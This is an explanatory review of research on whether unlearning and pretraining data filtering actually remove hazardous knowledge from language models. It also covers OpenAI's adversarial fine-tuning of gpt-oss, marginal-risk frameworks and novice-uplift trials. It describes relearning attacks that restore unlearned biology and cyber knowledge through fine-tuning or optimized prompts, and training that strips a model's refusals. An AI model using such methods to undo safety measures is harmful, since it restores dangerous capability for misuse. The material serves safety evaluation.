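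Gemini often returned an empty answer with a notice that named the book it would have recited and the position of the passage. This filter lowered Gemini's coverage of some books, so those figures may understate what the model had memorized. The researchers infer from these notices that Google keeps copies of the books to check outputs against. That would show that Google has the text, but not that it trained on those copies.

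## Relearning facts that were removed or never taught

A model that recites Atwood's writing after fine-tuning on Murakami's cannot have learned the text from the fine-tuning data. In tests of dangerous knowledge, the source is usually harder to identify. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget hazardous biology, and an outsider then fine-tunes it on biology papers until it answers test questions on the subject. The model may have retained the answers in its parameters, or it may have learned them from the papers. The same uncertainty arises when a developer fine-tunes its own model to find out how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

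Unlearning means training a model to forget something. One common method lowers the probability of the unwanted text while keeping other text likely. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it processes such text. Either method can lower test scores to the level of guessing, but the knowledge may still be in the parameters, and an outsider could elicit it with little effort.

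### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish knowledge that unlearning hid from knowledge that fine-tuning added. They randomly divide the facts that unlearning targeted into five parts, fine-tune the unlearned model on four of them, and test it on the fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, gives no clue that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. If the model gets the king's date right after fine-tuning on the other facts, it must have held that date already, and the fine-tuning only undid a general tendency to get such questions wrong.

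Their definition of removal is counterfactual. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and unlearning has removed this fact if the model's parameters would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. Nobody can check this directly, so the test on held-out facts serves as an approximation.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. They used three collections of facts that it had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark whose questions stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. They cut the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785 so that no two relied on the same information. Each run used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing.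 They report:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The rate was at least 88 per cent for every method and collection when unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. In one series of tests on historical dates, fine-tuning still brought back much of the forgotten material even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on unrelated questions to 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

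The argument fails if the fine-tuning facts give clues to the test facts. To check, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and ran the same fine-tuning on a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out birth years was 31.2 per cent, while guessing among the four options would average 25 per cent. Luck could explain the difference, because a guesser's score on 157 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points and they reported the best result from several learning rates and training lengths. They had no such control for the other three collections, because every available model had already learned those facts.

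### How guessing inflates a recovery rate

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose it knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, and solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (a − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate divides one uncorrected accuracy by another. In the invented example below, each model answers 100 held-out questions.

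| Model | Answers it knows | Lucky guesses | Score | Uncorrected recovery | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 13 of 52 | 61 | – | – |
| Unlearned, then fine-tuned | 12 | 22 of 88 | 34 | 56% | 25% |
| Fact-free model | 0 | 25 of 100 | 25 | 41% | 0% |

The unlearned model recovered a quarter of the original model's knowledge, but the uncorrected ratio is more than half. A model with none of that knowledge would still appear to recover 41 per cent by guessing. The distortion is worse when the original model is weaker. If the original had scored only 40, the model that was guessing would appear to recover 63 per cent.

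The correction matters little when recovery is nearly complete. If Llama 3 originally scored 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of 52.8 per cent and a corrected recovery rate of 79 per cent. Both rates suggest that most of the knowledge was still there.

The correction can change the conclusion for a method that works better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning usually alters the few directions in which a model's activations vary most, and that fine-tuning quickly reverses those changes. The paper's method acts on the remaining directions. The researchers repeated the held-out test on cybersecurity questions with Llama 3.1, which scored 57.6 per cent before unlearning. The ratios here use that score as the denominator because they did not fine-tune the original model.

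| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on other facts | Uncorrected recovery | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 95% | 91% |
| Xiao and colleagues' best combination | 25.9% | 31.6% | 55% | 20% |

The result for RMU confirms Deeb and Roger's finding on a newer model. The other result shows that the finding does not extend to every later method, but it does not prove that the facts were removed. Each fact could still be stored in a different place in the model, so that retraining on some would not recover the others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit of their test.

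### Why facts taught late are a poor test

Invented facts make the cleanest controls, since no model can have been trained on them before. Many unlearning studies therefore teach a model fictitious facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. Deeb and Roger did this with made-up birthdays. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for two of the three unlearning methods, but still high for the third, RMU. If the model had known nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25 per cent, so very little had come back with the first two methods.

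They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. If so, a study that removes recently taught facts may make an unlearning method look more robust than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. They tested only one such dataset, so it is uncertain how widely this applies.

An earlier version of the birthday list accidentally included a few names twice, with different years. With that list, fine-tuning did recover the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods. The duplicates had reversed the finding because they made some of the facts not independent.

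Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect facts taught late when they are still present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent after unlearning and returned to 83 per cent after fine-tuning on other birthdays. This makes it more plausible that the low recovery in the main birthday experiment reflects real loss, although here the researchers had hidden the facts artificially.

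### Ordinary web text brings the scores back

Fine-tuning on unrelated text leaves even less room for new teaching. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied RMU and another method, LLMU, to two models and then fine-tuned them on general web pages. These are the scores on WMDP's biology questions:

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|
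| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

Training ran for 1,000 steps, but 100 were usually enough. A random sample of web pages may contain some biology, but a model could hardly learn the answers to hundreds of specialist questions from it in so few steps.

The scores after unlearning are also suspicious because they are below 25 per cent, the score a model would get by guessing if it had merely lost the knowledge. These models often gave no usable answer. The Llama model that scored 3 per cent was right 59 per cent of the time when it did choose an option. Correcting its overall score for guessing would give a negative number, a sign that the model is not guessing at random.

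A score near 25 per cent can also mislead. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that a wrong choice may mean that the model lost the fact, that it now ranks the options differently, or that it can no longer produce coherent text. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports examples from four models. The methods that looked best before relearning were often those whose effects relearning reversed most, and Zephyr unlearned with RMU regained 28 points from a score near chance. One method had damaged Zephyr so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26 per cent. Relearning raised that to 55 per cent and also raised accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material by 17 points.

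### Whether relearning tests teach the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, dispute how much such tests prove. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on up to 500 questions from a popular set about fictitious authors. The model was released before the set was created, so it could not have known anything about these people, yet its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model choose. There were ten questions per author, so some of the gain may also have come from training on other questions about the same person, unless the researchers put all of each author's questions in either the training set or the held-out set.

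Deeb and Roger ran the same control on their birthday dataset and got the opposite result. Independence therefore has to be checked for each dataset, and the 88 per cent figure is open to some doubt because it comes from datasets without that control. A lack of independence does not explain the results with general web text, where the model had no similar questions to learn from.

Feng and colleagues also object to the format of the test. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question by whether the model assigns the highest probability to the correct answer's letter or to its full text. They found that fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when they scored letters, but often not when they scored text. The gap was largest for models unlearned with a method called NPO. Deeb and Roger used the multiple-choice format for both fine-tuning and testing, so their recovery rates may not apply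 when a user asks open questions.

Even a prompt can give a model answers. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 freely chosen tokens can encode about 1,500 bits, enough for the answers to 55 per cent of the roughly 1,300 WMDP biology questions, which take about 1,430. To show that this can happen, they optimized a prompt on a model that they had overtrained on the test questions. The prompt raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. But an earlier study that used optimized prompts had optimized them on fewer than ten questions, which leaves much less opportunity to encode answers to the rest.

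Comparing an unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge would settle most of these disputes. An evaluator can fine-tune both in the same way and subtract the comparison model's improvement from the unlearned model's. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes such a comparison model in its relearning tests. With one training algorithm, neither the unlearned models nor the comparison model improved at all, and the paper concludes that a setting in which nothing recovers provides no evidence about robustness.

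In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to show that models can behave almost identically yet retain different knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost indistinguishable in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random parameters only to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three were fine-tuned on the same Korean text, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its parameters.

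### Models trained without the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) supply the missing comparison for dangerous biology. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and amount of training.

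Before comparing them, the researchers had to deal with a weakness in the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, and three larger models given only the four options got between 50 and 55 per cent. The correction for guessing assumes a floor of 25 per cent, so it would count these models as knowing about a third of the answers to questions they were never shown.

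O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. They also prepared a fill-in version, in which the model reads the question without the list of options and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to each of the four answers.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Unfiltered, corrected | Filtered, corrected |
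|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 868 questions | 42.97% | 35.37% | 24% | 14% |
| Fill-in, 1,076 questions | 36.34% | 24.44% | 15% | About 0% |

On the fill-in test, the filtered model did no better than chance. Three variants of the filter gave similar scores of 34 to 37 per cent on multiple choice and 25 to 27 per cent on fill-in, so luck in a single training run is unlikely to explain the gap. Average performance on four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent.

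Most of the 14 per cent that the filtered model seems to know on multiple choice may be guesswork. Without seeing the questions, the three larger models still got between 27 and 34 per cent of the 868 right that remain after the 405 deleted questions are subtracted from their totals. The realistic floor for this test is therefore somewhat above 25 per cent, not far below the filtered model's score of 35.37. General biology that passed the filter could account for the rest.

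Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain the filtered model's lower score. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing any that their filter flagged, and both models gained about 2 points. This also suggests that practice with the format adds little when the knowledge is absent. By comparison, the RMU model regained 26 points in Xiao and colleagues' test.

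Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. Ordinary text can restore access to knowledge a model already has, but it can't teach the model specialist facts it never learned.

### How much training the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Unlike in the held-out design, the fine-tuning set included papers used to write the benchmark questions, so any improvement could come from facts the models learned during fine-tuning.

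Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for a 300-million-token training run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the additional training steps are cheap, but expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions, for example, cost more than $200,000 to make. The filter therefore offers little protection against someone who already has a suitable collection of documents. It also fails when the prompt contains the information, since the filtered models could answer questions about a passage they were given.

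*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) found much less resistance. It filtered medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, these models predicted such papers as well as unfiltered models did. The models were smaller and the subject broader than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the most important difference is probably the measure. Loss on medical papers falls as soon as a model picks up their vocabulary and style, like the insurer's house style in the earlier example, whereas answering a specialist question requires a particular fact.

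Glarou and Jaggi also trained models that periodically unlearned some of the removed medical text during pretraining. The largest of these needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as the model whose data was only filtered. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model never saw the material, because the slower model here had been trained on it in a way designed to make it harder to learn.

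Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored nearly all of the lost ability, using at most about $80 of computing. The researchers could measure this recovery because they had also trained a version of each model on unfiltered data. They note that an earlier study of Evo 2, a genome model trained on filtered data, showed improvement after fine-tuning but had no unfiltered version for comparison, so it could not show how much of the lost ability had returned.

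Filtering can also leave more knowledge in a model than the list of deleted documents suggests. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, even before fine-tuning, Evo 2's internal activations could be used to make some predictions about the excluded viruses about as well as those of a model trained without filtering. Evo 2 may have learned patterns from related sequences that carry over. With text, the more common problem is documents that the filter misses, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says the method's main weakness is that data is hard to label accurately at scale. Both problems contaminate the baseline with knowledge that filtering was meant to remove.

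Where the filter has worked, researchers can also estimate which text taught the model. *Bergson* (2026) describes fine-tuning the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, most of them from the removed subject, and estimating how much each token contributed to its performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the most influential 10 per cent of tokens raised the model's loss on the evaluation by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for leaving out a random 10 per cent.

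## Fine-tuning gpt-oss for dangerous capability and comparing it with other models

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on dangerous biology to see how long a safeguard would last. In 2025, OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss-120b, a far more capable model. It is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its weights (parameters) and fine-tune it. Because OpenAI could not recall the model once it was out, it fine-tuned one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity before the release in August.

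Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the results of fine-tuning gpt-oss with three baselines. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the extra training | What did the training add? |
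| o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its risk threshold | Did gpt-oss reach the threshold? |
| Other open-weight models | What would the release add to what people could already download? |

### Scores on four biology tests

The first test has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people mostly pick up from experience or colleagues. The second requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses published procedures. Experts wrote the procedures in TroubleshootingBench from their own laboratory work so that a model could not find them online. All scores are percentages.

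| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before extra training | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Trained not to refuse | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with web browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, without refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
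| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Subtracting each baseline from the final gpt-oss scores gives three very different pictures, in percentage points:

| Test | Compared with gpt-oss before training | Compared with o3 | Compared with the best other open-weight model |
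|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | +7.7 | −1.2 | +1.1 |
| Long answers | +71.5 | −0.5 | −5.3 |
| ProtocolQA | +1.7 | −11.0 | +4.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +2.7 | −6.5 | +7.3 |

### What the extra training added

Most of the 71.5-point gain on the long answers comes from elicitation. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, and training it not to refuse was enough to raise the score to 62.5.

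Web browsing makes the rest of the comparison harder to interpret, because a model's score then includes whatever it finds on the web while answering. On tacit knowledge, adding browsing raised the score by 8.4 points, while biology training raised it by only 0.3. gpt-oss could already use a browser before fine-tuning, so a user could probably have had much of the browsing gain without it. Comparing the first row of scores with the fourth therefore counts the browsing gain as an effect of training.

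An evaluator could separate the effect of the biology training from the effect of browsing by testing the model before and after the training, each time with and without browsing. Wallace and colleagues report all of these combinations except the biology-trained model without browsing, which would show how much that model could do from its parameters alone.

With browsing available both before and after training, biology training added 0.3 points on tacit knowledge, 4.6 on the long answers, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench. The last two gains equal about three of ProtocolQA's 108 questions and about half a question out of TroubleshootingBench's 52, so they could easily be chance. The scores also do not show whether the training added knowledge or elicited what the model already had, though an attacker would benefit either way. A test on held-out facts might have distinguished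 the two.

The comparison is simpler in cybersecurity because the original model never refused and browsing hardly helped. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. The main test used capture-the-flag exercises, practice puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Training raised the score on professional-level exercises slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon, which training on security exercises is unlikely to fix.

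These scores count an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so an attacker willing to make more attempts would do better. The researchers estimated how much better with this formula:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If p is 20 per cent and α is 1, seven attempts are enough to solve 75 per cent of exercises. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, it takes 39. For the professional exercises, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts.

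They also tried to measure the effect of OpenAI's earlier decision to cut several biology datasets by about half before pretraining. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. After the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut seemed to have had little effect. But o4-mini is not a copy of gpt-oss trained on the full data. The result also does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues removed all the text they flagged instead of cutting it by half.

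### Using o3 to judge the threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rates a model's biological capability as High if the model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. Measuring this help directly requires trials with human participants. Wallace and colleagues instead used o3 as a reference point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model less capable than o3 should be too.

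Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored clearly below o3 on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which test laboratory procedures. The two models were almost level on the long answers and about a point apart on tacit knowledge, where OpenAI's paper and its model card differ on which was ahead. They also did about equally well on average in four further tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The claim that gpt-oss was less capable than o3 therefore depends mainly on the tests of laboratory procedures.

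METR (2025), an evaluation organisation that reviewed the study's method, explains that ProtocolQA mattered so much because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for extra checks on this test. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR also asked for training closer to what ProtocolQA measures. OpenAI added this, but gpt-oss still scored only about half as high as the experts.

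OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it makes such decisions through a holistic process. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them. Readers can use the published scores to compare gpt-oss with o3, but not to tell how close either model was to High.

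METR's review was also limited to the method and did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. By OpenAI's count, the company adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations.

### What the release added to existing open models

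Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the best other open-weight model on three of the four tests, but it had browsing and extra training that the other models lacked. Wallace and colleagues used only special prompts to get round the other models' refusals. They acknowledge that these differences led them to underestimate what an attacker could get from those models.

A fairer comparison uses the version of gpt-oss that was trained not to refuse but had no browsing or biology training. That version trailed the best other model by 7.6 points on tacit knowledge, 14.3 on the long answers and 1.3 on ProtocolQA, but led by 5.3 on TroubleshootingBench.

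Because the unequal conditions favoured gpt-oss, a model that matched it anyway was probably at least as capable, which supports one of the study's arguments. This reasoning applies to the long answers, where all three competitors scored within the margin of error of fine-tuned gpt-oss, but not to TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss had a clear lead. Someone would have to give the other models the same training and tools to find out how much of that lead would remain. The study also treats test scores as the only thing that matters, although a model that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune could add risk without scoring higher.

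The apparent effect of releasing gpt-oss also depended heavily on which models it was compared with. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other developers released them partway through the study. On tacit knowledge, fine-tuned gpt-oss was 7.0 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 but only 1.1 ahead of Kimi K2. The release of Kimi K2 before gpt-oss therefore reduced the apparent effect by more than four-fifths.

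### Marginal risk in six steps

The comparison with other open models is meant to measure marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as how much open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or existing technology such as web search. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same information is easy to find online.

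They propose six steps for assessing it. The gpt-oss study covers some of them much better than others.

| Step | What an assessor has to establish | What the gpt-oss study provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources | A description of the attacker and of the kinds of harm |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this misuse would occur without open models | Scores of other models, but no estimate of actual misuse |
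| 3. Existing defences | What already protects society | No assessment |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What the open model adds, given existing risks and defences | Differences in test scores |
| 5. Ease of defending against new risks | Whether new or improved defences could offset the addition | A call for investment, but no assessment |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion takes for granted | A detailed list of limitations |

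Wallace and colleagues did not set out to make a complete risk assessment, and incomplete ones are common. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined left out or only partly covered some steps of a risk assessment. They stress that those studies aren't wrong because of this, but that they aren't enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

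The framework does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two kinds of misuse as they stood in early 2024. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce than photo-editing software had, and defences were weak.

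Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing an open release with a more restricted one, in which people use the model through a service that the developer controls, as well as with the world as it is. The gpt-oss study does not make the comparison with a restricted release, which would have to include how well OpenAI's own monitoring and refusals work, since users can get round those too.

Kapoor and colleagues note that the framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits against the risk. It also cannot account for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

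### When each release raises the baseline

A more basic objection is that marginal risk can stay small at every release while the total keeps growing. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some test of dangerous capability, and developers release a new model only if it scores at most 3 points higher than the best one available. After ten releases that all follow this rule, the best open model could score 70.

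The general form is a sum in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (cₙ − cₙ₋₁) = cₙ − c₀

Here c₀ is the capability of the best open model at the start, and cₙ is the capability of the best one after n releases. Each developer assesses one of the differences on the left, and nobody has to assess the total on the right. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could gradually push open models to High or beyond without any single clear jump, and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

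A defender of marginal risk can reply that a developer controls only its own release. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding gpt-oss would prevent little misuse. This is a good argument about one decision, but every other developer can use it too, and each model released on these grounds becomes part of the baseline for the next. Two companies with similar models could each justify a release by citing the other's model.

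The defender can also reply that the sum measures capability, while Kapoor and colleagues' framework is about risk. If defences improve as quickly as models do, 30 more points on a test may not mean more harm. The framework's third and fifth steps are meant to account for this. The reply therefore works only for assessments that examine defences, which the gpt-oss study does not do.

The most practical answer is to add a fixed limit. In the example, a limit of 55 would allow five releases and stop the sixth, however small its addition. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to work like this, since it does not rise when a competitor releases a better model. But outsiders can rely on such a limit only if they know what it is and whether the developer has moved it. One company's limit also cannot stop another company from exceeding it, and once that happens, the first company is again withholding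 something people can get elsewhere. Controlling the total would therefore require an agreement among developers or a rule that binds them all.

### Comparisons in 2026

OpenAI's approach has not become standard practice. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developers had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. They add that no common procedure exists and that results depend on the data and settings used. A small gain may therefore reflect weak fine-tuning by the evaluators rather than a limit on what the model can do.

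*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers measure both the worst case and the marginal risk by fine-tuning a model as an attacker would, then comparing it with existing tools and closed models. It also recommends repeating the affected tests after any material change to the model, its training or its tools. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

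The amount of testing they recommend depends on how an open model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standardized tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves effort, but as closed models improve, an open model of a given capability falls further behind them and qualifies for lighter checks, even though it can do as much harm as before.

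The framework guards against this with red lines, which are fixed outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do. It also says developers should periodically review whether many small increases have added up. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it. By that reasoning, a score just below o3's is less reassuring for gpt-oss than it would be for a closed model like o3.

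Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The early stages give a developer time to act on what testers find, which it can't do once the weights are public.

The model rankings of August 2025 are now out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the OpenAI model's score as 68 per cent on a test of rare specialist knowledge, one of the four tests SecureBio had used for gpt-oss. It also reports that the model beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Another OpenAI model that SecureBio tested before release scored 52.0 per cent on the full virology test, also above every expert who took it. o3 can still serve as a fixed reference point for a threshold, but it no longer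 shows what the best closed models can do. To estimate what a new open-weight release would add, a developer has to compare it with models that people can download now, such as GLM-5.3. Comparing it with DeepSeek R1-0528 would count capabilities as new when releases after R1-0528 had already made them available.

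## Novices with and without a language model in biology trials

OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model would help novices, but the gpt-oss study compared only the scores of models. A score shows how often a model answers correctly when an evaluator gives it a complete, well-worded question. Researchers call what a model adds for the people who use it uplift:

uplift = success rate of people with the model − success rate of similar people without it

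Many studies divide the two rates instead of subtracting them.

A model may score highly on a test and still provide little uplift, because the same information may be easy to find online. A novice may also ask the wrong question, fail to notice a wrong answer or lack the manual skill to follow a right one. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the organisers of a later laboratory trial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a more recent test, in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Neither test includes a group of people working without a model, so neither can measure uplift.

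Nobody can observe the same person doing a task for the first time both with and without a model. Comparing people who choose to use models with people who don't would mix the effect of the model with differences in ability or motivation. Randomly assigning who gets a model should make the two groups alike on average in everything else. The 400-model experiment was based on the same principle, with each model trained on a random quarter of the documents.

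### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

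Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told them what result each task required but not how to get it. The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

The trial had five tasks, all with harmless materials. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

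| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

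The last row represents 4 of the 77 people with models and 5 of the 76 without. The model group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect.

### What the trial can exclude when almost everyone fails

The interval for the core tasks covers the true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the result. These range from models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to models raising it to more than two and a half times. So few people succeeded that two more finishing in the model group would have changed the estimated ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

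The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that models would raise completion from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, a gain of 21.6 points. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected a rise from 12 to 27 per cent, or 15 points. The trial makes gains of that size very unlikely for these participants, models and tasks.

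But both predictions also amount to roughly a doubling, which the trial can't exclude. If the true rates were 4 per cent without models and 8 per cent with them, the difference would be only 4 percentage points, which is within both intervals. The trial is therefore good evidence that models in mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether models increased the small number who could. Such an increase could still matter if a great many people were trying.

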